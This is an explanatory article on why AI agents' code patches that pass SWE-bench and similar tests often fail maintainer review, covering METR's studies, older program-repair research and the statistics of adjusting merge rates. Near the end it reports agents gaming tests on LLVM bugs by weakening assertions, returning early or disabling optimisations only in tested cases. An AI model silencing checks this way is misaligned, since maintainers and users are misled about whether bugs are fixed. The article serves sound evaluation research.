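# AI-written code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not merge

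## How tests and maintainers each judge a code change

AI agents write many code changes that pass a project's automated tests but that its maintainers would reject. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistency among the human reviewers.

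Those agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so the figure does not show the limit of what AI can do. But it does affect how to interpret test scores, the usual measure of a coding agent.

### One issue, from report to merge

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a set of files with a record of every past change, often on the website GitHub. Work usually starts with an issue, a public note in which a user reports a bug or asks for a new feature. Someone then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request, which adds a description and a place for discussion. In a step called continuous integration, servers run the project's tests on the pull request and often a program that checks formatting.

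After that, a maintainer reads the patch. Maintainers can accept or refuse changes, and they are responsible for the code they accept. They may ask for revisions, sometimes over many rounds, before they merge the pull request (accept it into the project's main code). A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would merge it without substantial further work.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, by Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, defines code review as people assessing source code by hand, mainly to find defects and quality problems. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, researchers observed and interviewed developers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. The developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but their reviews dealt with defects less than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the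 team and produced alternative solutions to problems.

Some projects write down what they require of a code change. For Django, a popular framework for building websites, passing the tests is one of several requirements. Its ticket tracker has checkboxes for "Needs documentation", "Needs tests" and "Patch needs improvement", and Django's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to make sure that none of them is ticked. The project's review checklist covers code style, documentation for new features, release notes for changes that break older code, and a passing test suite. Django also advises contributors to keep changes minimal and leave unrelated code alone.

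### How SWE-bench turns that history into a benchmark

A benchmark for coding agents needs inexpensive, repeatable verdicts, which rules out asking a maintainer. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead reuses tests that the projects already had. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it in the same pull request, and that test can be run on anyone else's fix.

SWE-bench collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. It kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every pull request where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

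Each task splits the original pull request in two. The edits to test files become the grader's tests. The remaining edits are the golden patch, the human-written change that the project merged. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but neither half of the pull request.

To grade an agent's patch, a program restores the old repository, puts in the test edits, applies the patch and runs the tests. Two groups of them count:

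- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch. They check that the patch fixes what the issue describes.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without the golden patch. They check that the agent has not broken something that used to work.

A change gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All the tests come from test files that the original contributor edited, so a change can break code elsewhere in the repository and still pass, even if a test in another file would catch the damage.

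Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that tests alone were not enough to judge model-written code, because it was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. In the handful of patches they read closely, the models solved exactly the problem in the issue and did little to match the style of the surrounding code. The concern was remote at the time because Claude 2, the best model in their main experiment, resolved only 1.96% of the tasks.

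The more pressing worry was that the tests were too strict. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user filed an issue reporting that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, but the issue does not mention a warning, and the contributors had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this case to explain why the company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was removed if any of them had a serious objection. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained.

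The developers rated two faults on a scale: an issue too vague to work from, and tests that would fail a valid solution. Both faults lower scores. The developers could report the opposite fault, tests loose enough to pass a bad patch, only in a free-text box for other problems. The "Verified" label is therefore much better evidence that a task is fair to the agent than that a pass can be trusted.

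The 500 tasks also cover a narrow range of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of them come from Django and that 87% are bug fixes. The screeners expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to an audit that found faulty tests the screening had missed and signs that models had seen the solutions in training.

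### What a test can register

A test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the one the test's writer expected. It misses duplicated logic, needless changes, missing documentation and broken conventions because they do not change the result. It also misses faulty behaviour on inputs that nobody thought to try. Documentation is especially difficult to test because, as METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 points out, it is free prose, whose quality a test cannot easily check.

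Take an invented example. An online shop's code has a function, `parse_price`, that turns text into a number, and a user reports that it crashes on "1,200". The same repository already has a helper, `strip_separators`, which removes a comma whenever exactly three digits follow it. The golden patch simply calls the helper. It comes with one new test, that "1,200" gives 1200, and an older test, that "15.50" gives 15.5, must keep passing. An agent submits this instead:

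```python
def parse_price(text):
    text = re.sub(r",(?=\d{3}(?!\d))", "", text)
    return float(text)
```

The `re.sub` line repeats work the helper already does. Both tests pass, and the function gives the right answer on every input that the golden patch handles. Most maintainers would still send it back, because the comma rule is now in two places and anyone who changes one will have to remember to change the other. If the agent had also reformatted forty unrelated lines in the same file, the maintainer would have had to read those too, and the test results would not have changed.

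Suppose the agent had instead written `text = text.replace(",", "")`, which deletes every comma. This patch looks tidier than the other one and also passes both tests, but it is wrong. A German customer who types "12,50" means twelve and a half, and the function now returns 1250, whereas the old code at least stopped with an error.

Real patches also differ in ways that tests don't detect. METR published a human's and an agent's version of a function that cuts a string by visible characters. The agent's version checks the type of each argument, which the human's does not. It also finds every character boundary in the string before cutting, while the human's loop stops at the end of the slice. Neither difference affects the result of any of the 26 reference test cases. Whether maintainers would welcome the extra checks depends on the project's usual practice.

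### Two kinds of error and two standards

An automated grader is a program that runs a fixed set of tests on a patch and returns pass or fail. It can make two kinds of error: passing a bad patch or failing a good one.

| | The patch is a valid solution | The patch is not a valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Correct verdict | False acceptance |
| **The grader fails it** | False rejection | Correct verdict |

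The scikit-learn task can lead to false rejections, because an agent could make the `copy` argument work and still fail for leaving out a particular sentence. The patch that deletes every comma is a false acceptance.

The patch with the copied rule is harder to classify because the table does not define "valid". The grader was right to pass it if a valid patch only has to behave correctly, but passing it was a false acceptance if a valid patch must be one that a maintainer would merge. Two studies of the same patches could therefore report very different error rates even if the researchers agreed about all of the code, so a false acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows which standard they applied.

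Maintainers who review a patch judge its correctness as well as its quality, since they would not merge a wrong patch. METR therefore asked its reviewers to give a main reason for each refusal: the patch failed at its core task, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. The first two reasons mean that the patch is wrong, while the third covers patches that may work. A quality problem can later become a correctness problem, as when a rule is duplicated in the code and the two copies diverge.

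Both kinds of error arise because the contributor who wrote the tests already had a particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* observes of a later benchmark built the same way that such tests exist to validate that specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. They can require a detail that only this fix has, and they can miss a mistake that this fix did not make. This did little harm in the original project because a maintainer also read the code, but the benchmark uses only the tests.

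### "Plausible" and "correct" before the language models

Researchers in automated program repair, who have built bug-fixing tools since well before language models could program, encountered false acceptance a decade earlier. Their typical tool took a program and a set of tests, at least one of them failing, and tried small edits until every test passed. For years, they mostly counted a patch that passed every test as a fix. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), evaluations before 2015 seldom checked whether a patch did what the developers intended.

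In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) called a patch plausible if the patched program gave correct outputs on all the test inputs, and correct if it removed the defect. GenProg, the best-known tool, had been reported to fix 55 of 105 defects, but they found that it had produced a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, the patches were not even plausible, because some test scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code, not what it output. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues also built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 of the defects.

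In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with a second set of tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They took 998 buggy student programs from six beginners' assignments, each with two independent test suites. They had GenProg and a similar tool repair the programs using one suite, then scored the patches on the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite barely covered. Smith and colleagues called this overfitting to the tests, a term from machine learning. The students' own fixes also overfit, and the tools did no worse than the students.

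*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites overfitting in 92% to 98% of patches from the three older repair tools that Qi and colleagues examined, and in 73% to 81% in a later study of C programs. These rates are a poor guide to today's agents, because the old tools kept searching until a patch passed the same tests used to score it. A language model that works from the text of an issue and cannot see the tests has much less opportunity to fit its patch to them.

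*ComPass* (2026) still calls a patch plausible if it passes the original tests, correct if it also behaves the same as the fix the developer intended, and overfitting if it is plausible but not correct. The invented patch with the copied rule is correct by that definition, which doesn't cover whether a maintainer would merge it. Program repair research mostly left that question alone, though one team did ask people to work with GenProg's patches and found the patches at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues replied that the patches were wrong to begin with and that patches that delete code are easy to maintain.

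Some research on overseeing AI also uses tests in place of people, including what are called sandwiching experiments. In these, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts then judge the result. If the task is programming and a test suite replaces the experts, the experiment counts every wrongly accepted change as correct.

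## Maintainers' reviews of AI patches that had passed the tests

Reviewing a test-passing patch as a maintainer would is the direct way to find out whether it is mergeable. METR first did this in August 2025, with its own staff as the reviewers. In March 2026 it published a larger study in which real maintainers reviewed the patches.

### The pilot of August 2025

METR started from two of its own findings that were hard to reconcile. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, succeeded about half the time on program-graded tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Yet in a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI tools of the same period, and many of their tasks were also about an hour long. The researchers suspected that the grading explained part of the mismatch. AI companies train models partly on rewards that a program computes, so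 the models may have become better at what a program can check than at the other things a project needs.

The researchers took 18 issues from that trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a very large library of JavaScript functions, and 3 from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. Every issue had to have tests written by the developer who wrote the original fix, which may have favoured unusually well-defined work.

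Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked inside a basic agent, a program that let it search and edit files and run commands. Its prompt included instructions to test its solution and run any formatting checks the project had. It could not see the human author's tests. In several runs it found the original fix on GitHub, and the researchers discarded those runs.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then picked one run at random for each issue and reviewed 15 of those runs, leaving out three for lack of time. They checked each patch for five kinds of fault. Every patch had at least one, so none counted as mergeable.

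| Fault | Of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 (of 9 that needed any) | 3 |
| Formatting or typing problems | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate how often such patches are mergeable. Even if half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about one time in sixteen.

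Every patch reviewed in the pilot had at least three of the five faults, so none would have counted as mergeable even if the reviewers had forgiven both missing tests and bad formatting. In this small sample, passing the tests was a good sign that a patch's core functionality worked, but the other faults were roughly as common in patches that passed as in those that failed.

The staff also estimated how long a person would need to make each patch mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the others. Fixing a passing patch would therefore still take about a third as long as the original developers had spent on the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough. The staff had not written the original fixes, and made their estimates by comparing the agent's patch with the human one.

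Both projects are also stricter than most. They are mature, have hundreds of contributors, and require documentation, proper formatting and thorough tests. An agent might do better in a project with looser standards.

### Three of the pilot's patches

One of the four passing patches added a function that slices a string by grapheme clusters, the characters a reader sees. It was written for a stdlib-js issue called `slice-grapheme-clusters`. The emoji of a family of four is one cluster, but a computer stores it as several characters joined together, so JavaScript's built-in slicing function can split it. The issue lists the function's three required arguments and links to related code.

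The human author's tests cover ten kinds of input, including negative positions, emoji with skin tones, and Hindi and Chinese text. The agent's function passed them all, but the agent had written its own code to count the clusters instead of using stdlib-js's existing function, `numGraphemeClusters`. The invented `parse_price` patch had the same fault. The reviewers also marked the agent's patch down for its documentation, its formatting and inadequate tests. They found more faults in it, four in total, than in any of the other three passing patches, but estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix, their lowest estimate for a passing patch.

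A patch for hypothesis, a library that generates test data for a given type, failed its tests but was hardly further from being mergeable than the patches that had passed. Its estimated repair time was 20 minutes, less than their average. The issue asked the library to accept type aliases, which are second names for existing types. The agent's fix used the type behind the alias, but it missed that a user may have registered a special rule for the alias itself, which two tests check for.

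The third patch shows why such a study needs maintainers. Another stdlib-js issue was a request for a function that calls given code on every element of an array. The agent's version skips empty slots and returns the array when it has finished, while the human version doesn't skip them and returns nothing. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour, and no test covers them. METR's reviewer recorded no functional fault but could not tell which version was right, which a stdlib-js maintainer might have known.

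### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing framework. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample does not seem unusually hard or easy. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

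The patches came from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on new models. Five models wrote them: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four of the five are Anthropic's because its models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to look for false rejections.

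The results are not comparable with the pilot's because the tasks were much smaller. The human fix changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of the human fixes for these issues. They knew that humans had written some of the patches, but they didn't know which ones, or that the projects had merged those patches years before. In the pilot, the reviewers knew that an AI had written every patch they read.

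Hiding who wrote a patch matters because reviewers treat code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a revision that had passed continuous integration. They answered once for a human author and once for an AI. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 reviewers rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. More reviewers rated the AI revision lower than higher for every type of change. The difference was smallest for added tests, where 81 rated it lower and 39 rated it higher.

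METR does not claim that its reviewers could never guess which patches were AI-written. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and the golden patches are in the public history of projects that the reviewers help to run. Either kind of recognition could make the gap between AI and golden patches look larger than it is. A maintainer who suspected that a patch was AI-written might judge it more harshly, and one who remembered a golden patch might approve it too readily, which would set too high a standard for the agents. The second effect cannot have been overwhelming, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the golden patches.

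The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories as they stood before each fix. The researchers first removed stray debugging files, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. They then sent out the patches in waves, with no issue appearing twice in the same wave. Across the waves, one reviewer could receive up to six solutions to the same issue, one from each of five models and sometimes a golden patch. Reviewers could have grown stricter or more lenient as an issue came back, so METR tested whether merge rates differed in later waves, after allowing for the model and the issue, and found no sign that they did.

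The maintainers had instructions to review just as they normally would, with two exceptions:

- They had no continuous integration, because it would not run on such old versions of the code. They saw neither test results nor formatting checks, and knew only that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.
- They were to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

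The second exception clearly favours the agents, because all four passing patches in the pilot lacked adequate tests. The effect of the first is harder to judge. In a real project, an automatic check would often catch bad formatting before a maintainer saw it, so some refusals might never have happened. But a reviewer who cannot run the code, and who has just heard that it passed its tests, may miss a bug.

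The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and wrote comments. They also rated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to something they would merge.

### How often the maintainers refused

After an adjustment for how strictly the reviewers judged the golden patches, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The five models passed the tests on an average of about 56% of the issues, so maintainers would reject a little over two in five of the passing patches. METR describes this share as roughly half.

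"Turn down" here means that the maintainer requested changes. In ordinary work, the patch may still be merged a day later. If the requested changes were trivial, most of the refused patches would have scored highly for progress. METR therefore repeated the comparison, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least about 80% of the way to mergeable. Around 85% of golden patches met that threshold. The agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so many of the refused patches needed more than minor changes, at least in the maintainers' opinion.

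The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest's gap may be larger because the project is more demanding, because its tests check less, or because the one pytest maintainer in the study is a demanding reviewer. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so there is no way to separate the project's standards from the reviewer's. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so their reviews don't show how often two people would agree about the same patch.

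METR calculated its standard errors by resampling patches, so they measure how much the result might change with other patches but the same four reviewers. Four different maintainers could have changed it by more. The gap was several times its standard error in each project, so its existence is well supported, but its exact size is much less certain.

### The reasons they gave

Each refusal has at most one recorded main reason (a core fault, damage to other code or poor quality), and some have none. A patch refused for a core fault may therefore have had quality problems too.

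Maintainers refused some patches for functional faults, concluding that the code had a bug or did not resolve the issue even though it had passed every test. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as calling these cases "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals. The tests wrongly accepted these patches even by the narrower standard that a patch need only behave correctly, and better prompting about style would not have fixed them. However, these judgments rest on the maintainers' reading of the code, since they had no test runs to confirm the faults they suspected.

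The mix of reasons changed from model to model, in ways that the test scores alone would hide:

| Model | AI patches that passed the tests | What changed in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more merges, but also more core faults among passing patches |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more merges; fewer patches failed the tests and more fell short only on quality |
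| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models |

Part of the jump from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet therefore consisted of patches that maintainers thought did not work. Claude Opus 4 raised the test score again, but maintainers would have merged almost no more of its patches. This was still progress, because a working patch in poor style is closer to mergeable than one that fails its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in quality, which the tests do not measure. GPT-5 passed on nearly the same number of issues as Opus 4, but maintainers would have had more to clean up. These comparisons are rougher than the overall gap because they rest on 30 to 63 passing patches per model, from three projects.

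Quality is partly a matter of taste. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, a deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, argues that whether style is good or bad depends on the maintainer's opinion. The same maintainers also rejected many golden patches, which supports his point. But the adjustment removes the effect of strictness that applies equally to human and AI code, so the remaining gap is how much worse the agents' patches did than human ones with the same reviewers. Taste also cannot explain the functional faults.

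Ritter also noticed that the maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. This is expected, because SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch such breakage. Breaking other code is also the kind of fault reviewers are most likely to miss when they read a change without running the project's full tests.

### First drafts against finished work

METR cautions that the result is not a fair comparison of AI and human programmers. The agents submitted first drafts, while the golden patches were final versions of human work that may have gone through several rounds of review before the project merged them.

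That difference can be large. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 334 bug fixes for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Reviewers had accepted fewer than half of these fixes without asking the human author for corrections. An agent whose first draft needs changes about half the time may therefore not be doing worse than professional compiler developers, though LLVM is a harder setting than the three Python projects. The March study still measures how much a test score overstates the share of issues that an agent can resolve without help.

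Better instructions might also close part of the gap. The agents were working on a benchmark that rewards passing tests, and METR thinks more careful prompting would probably resolve many of the complaints about style and project conventions. In the pilot, however, the prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run the project's formatting checks, and three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing problems, so prompting may help less than METR expects, at least with older models.

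The results may also depend on the choice of agent program. All the March patches came from one program, which tends to score lower than AI companies report for the same models. METR guesses that a better program would raise test scores and merge rates about equally, but has not tested this. Maintainers may also come to care less about some conventions that exist to help human readers if agents write and review most of a project's code.

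### Newer models

The newest model in the March study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. When the study appeared, The Decoder pointed out that much of the recent enthusiasm for AI coding was about later models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reported that Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, thinks even a large gap closes fast at the current rate of progress.

As of early December 2026, no blind review of later models by maintainers appears to have come out. METR's *Notes* page, where the group posts "rough/unpolished" updates, lists the March study but no successor through mid-November. The estimate of roughly half therefore describes models more than a year old.

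The closest thing to a follow-up is the work on LLVM, which includes one later model, DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025. Zheng and colleagues gave 229 recent LLVM bugs to five models, running each model in both a general agent program and one they had built for compilers. An active LLVM maintainer then judged whether each patch that passed the tests was technically sound and worth a developer's time to review, which is a lower bar than merging it.

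Even so, the maintainer found most of the passing patches invalid. Only 21% to 42% were valid, depending on the model and the agent. DeepSeek V3.2 was at the upper end, with 37% in one agent and 42% in the other. GPT-5 in the specialised agent solved the most bugs. It passed the tests on 118 of the 229, and 46 of those patches were valid. The review hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the tests were a reasonable guide to which model was better, even though they greatly overstated how many bugs each had fixed. The maintainer also judged some of the agents' patches to be better than the fixes LLVM had adopted.

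One person's verdicts on agents' patches are weaker evidence than a blind comparison of those patches with human-written ones. False acceptances may also be more common here than on SWE-bench, because the LLVM agents could run the tests up to 25 times as they worked, and Zheng and colleagues observed that models tend to stop once the tests pass. In this respect, the LLVM agents are closer to the old program repair tools.

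Some of the invalid patches removed the symptom but left the bug in place. Compilers contain assertions, which are checks that halt the program when a condition that should always be true is false. When such a check caused a crash, a model sometimes weakened the check or made the function return before reaching it. Other patches turned off the faulty optimisation in the cases the tests covered, or worked only for the example in the bug report.

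Crashes seem especially easy to silence in this way. The maintainer accepted on average 35% of the specialised agent's passing patches for crashes, and 48% of those for miscompilations, in which the compiler runs normally but produces wrong code. The tests for a miscompilation include a tool that checks whether the compiler's output still means the same as its input, so a patch cannot pass just by keeping the compiler running.

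## How the size of the gap depends on the calculation

METR's 24.2-point gap is an adjusted figure. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. With a few corrupted patches excluded, the agents passed the tests for about 57% of the issues, and maintainers would have merged their patches for about 22%.

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 golden patches, or about 68%, which METR calls the golden baseline. To adjust the merge rates, METR divides each model's rate by this baseline, which raises the average from 22% to about 33%. The test scores don't change, because all the golden patches pass the tests, so the gap shrinks by about 11 points.

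### What dividing by 68% assumes

Suppose that a share *q* of a batch of patches is truly mergeable. Maintainers accept a mergeable patch with probability *b* and an unmergeable one with probability *f*. The patches they accept are then a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through, and the acceptance rate *r* is

r = bq + f(1 − q)

Solving for the true share gives

q = (r − f) / (b − f)

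Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In METR's study, the imperfect test is the maintainer's review.

METR's division is the case where *f* is zero and *b* is 0.68. It is exactly right only if three assumptions hold, all of them open to doubt: maintainers never accept a bad patch, every golden patch is mergeable, and maintainers accept a mergeable AI patch as often as a mergeable human one.

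In METR's own example, a model has a merge rate of 34%, and dividing by 0.68 gives an adjusted score of 50%. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the true share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. If they accept one in five, it is about 29%. Allowing for bad patches always lowers the score when *r* is below *b*, because some of the accepted patches should not count. METR therefore makes the agents look better by assuming that maintainers accept no bad patches. It did not calculate these alternatives, but on its figures an *f* of 10% would widen the average gap from 24 points to about 28.

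Reviewers miss problems. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study in which 54% to 56% of code reviews missed bugs. This makes it unlikely that *f* is zero, but the figure is not an estimate of *f*, since a change with an undiscovered bug may still be worth merging. METR's maintainers also worked without test runs and had heard that the patches passed a grader.

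The 31 patches that had failed the tests are some evidence in the other direction. They covered 27 issues, and maintainers approved a patch for only one of those issues, so they seldom approved plainly broken code. But the faults that matter here are the ones that tests miss, which are presumably harder to spot. To measure *f* properly, researchers would have to slip known bad patches into the reviews, as METR did with golden patches.

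### The uncertainty in the baseline

METR acknowledges that it calculated its error bars as if the 68% baseline were exact. The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%. The adjusted score of the model in METR's example would be 62% with a baseline of 55%, and 42% with a baseline of 81%.

The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the uncertainty includes this source of error. With *f* fixed at zero, the variance of the adjusted score is

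[r(1 − r)/n + q²b(1 − b)/m] / b²

where *n* is the number of the model's patches and *m* the number of golden patches. The first term reflects chance variation in the model's merge rate and the second reflects chance variation in the baseline. For a merge rate of 34% on 95 issues, the second term, which METR leaves out, is about a third of the total.

Error in the 68% matters more for the average gap. Chance errors in the five models' merge rates partly cancel out, but all five rates are divided by the same 68%, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction. Including this error raises the standard error of the average gap from 2.7 points to about 4.3. The 95% interval is then roughly 16 to 33 points, compared with 19 to 29 using METR's own standard error.

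This range is much wider but still far from zero. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. For the adjusted gap to be zero, the baseline would also have to be about 39%, which is well below the bottom of its interval.

### Why maintainers refused code their projects had merged

Dividing by the baseline makes sense if the 15 refused golden patches were good patches that another reviewer might have accepted. This is plausible because reviewers often disagree. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) examined 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities, and found that 15% to 37% of the patch revisions they studied received both positive and negative scores. When the scores were evenly balanced, the projects still eventually merged the patch 71% of the time. One maintainer's request for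 changes is therefore weak evidence that a project would permanently reject a patch.

Developers disagree even about narrower questions than whether to merge. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) showed professional developers 189 patches from older repair tools, each beside the human fix, and asked only whether the two were equivalent. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. Some of the disagreement came from "don't know" answers. The researchers later asked 11 developers who had differed from the majority to look again, without telling them that they had differed. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer.

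However, this kind of noise doesn't fit well with an *f* of zero. A reviewer who rejects a third of good patches more or less at random would probably also accept some bad ones. If the rejections are noise, METR was right to adjust for them but should have adjusted for wrong acceptances too.

Consistent strictness fits METR's formula better, because a strict reviewer can reject many good patches and still accept almost no bad ones. The maintainers' ratings suggest that much of the disagreement came from this kind of strictness. Maintainers rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected golden patches can't have needed much more work.

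Standards may also have risen since the projects merged these patches, some of them years ago, in which case some refusals were correct by today's standards and were not errors. If 7 of the 15 refused patches do fall short now, maintainers accepted 32 of the 40 mergeable ones, so *b* is 80% and the adjusted score in METR's example falls from 50% to 42.5%. The adjusted score would also fall if some golden patches were mediocre from the start and were merged only because the original reviewer was lenient, and a benchmark built from merged patches will include a few of those.

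Missing context could have a similar effect. Golden patches contain decisions that contributors made in discussions outside the issue, such as the exact deprecation warning in the scikit-learn task. A maintainer who reads the patch years later without that discussion may wonder why the contributors made them. An agent works only from the issue and the code, so its patches contain fewer such decisions. Maintainers may therefore have rejected mergeable golden patches more often than they would reject mergeable AI patches, which would make the golden-patch baseline too low for the agents.

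The unadjusted figures are a more direct guide to what today's maintainers would do with an agent's first submission, because maintainers are just as strict with real contributors. The adjusted figures are better for comparing agents' patches with human ones.

### If maintainers recognised the patches

Most of the problems so far suggest that METR's adjustment was too generous to the agents. If maintainers approved some golden patches because they remembered them, that would have raised the baseline and had the opposite effect. If five of the 32 approvals happened for this reason, the correct baseline is about 57% and the average gap is about 18 points. The gap would disappear only if recognition explained 13 or 14 of the 32.

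Bias against patches that looked AI-written would work in the same direction. If it made METR's maintainers accept mergeable AI patches only 58% of the time, the average gap would be about 19 points.

This is a known weakness of applying an error rate measured on one source of work to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied it with language models as the judges. The key measure is *b* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge's *b* − *f* was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. When the difference is that large, using a single correction for both models can do more harm than using none. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. METR's maintainers may be far more consistent across sources, but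 METR measured their error rate only on human patches.

### Other choices about what counts

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as a refusal, on the assumption that the tests never reject a patch a maintainer would merge. Its evidence is the 27 issues described above, where the tests rejected one valid patch. METR attributes that rejection to a fault in the tests, though the maintainer could have been wrong. When METR corrected for this 3.7% rate, the results were similar, and on its figures the average adjusted gap would fall by only about two points.

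However, these patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would cut the adjusted gap to about 12 points. OpenAI found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that a model often failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample cannot show how common the problem is in the whole benchmark.

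If the tests often rejected good patches, those patches would offset the bad ones that wrongly passed. The gap would narrow, but a patch that passed would be no more likely to be one that maintainers would merge.

Looking only at patches that passed avoids the assumption. METR made this comparison too, and maintainers accepted the agents' patches less often than the golden ones. It is the right comparison for someone who has a passing patch and wants to know how far to trust it, but a poor way to rank models, because a better model also passes on harder issues. A model with 15 mergeable patches out of 30 that passed has a higher rate than one with 24 out of 60, but the second has resolved more issues.

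Under METR's looser criterion, which accepts patches rated at least about 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. METR describes the agents' scores under this criterion as roughly half of their test scores, but subtracting 23.8 points from the 57% test score leaves about 33%, which is about three fifths of the test score. Dividing the 33% by the 85% of golden patches that met the same criterion raises that fraction to about two thirds. Small complaints therefore account for a good part of the gap, but not most of it.

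| Calculation | Average gap in points | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge decisions, unadjusted | 34.9 | METR |
| Merge decisions, divided by 68% | 24.2 | METR |
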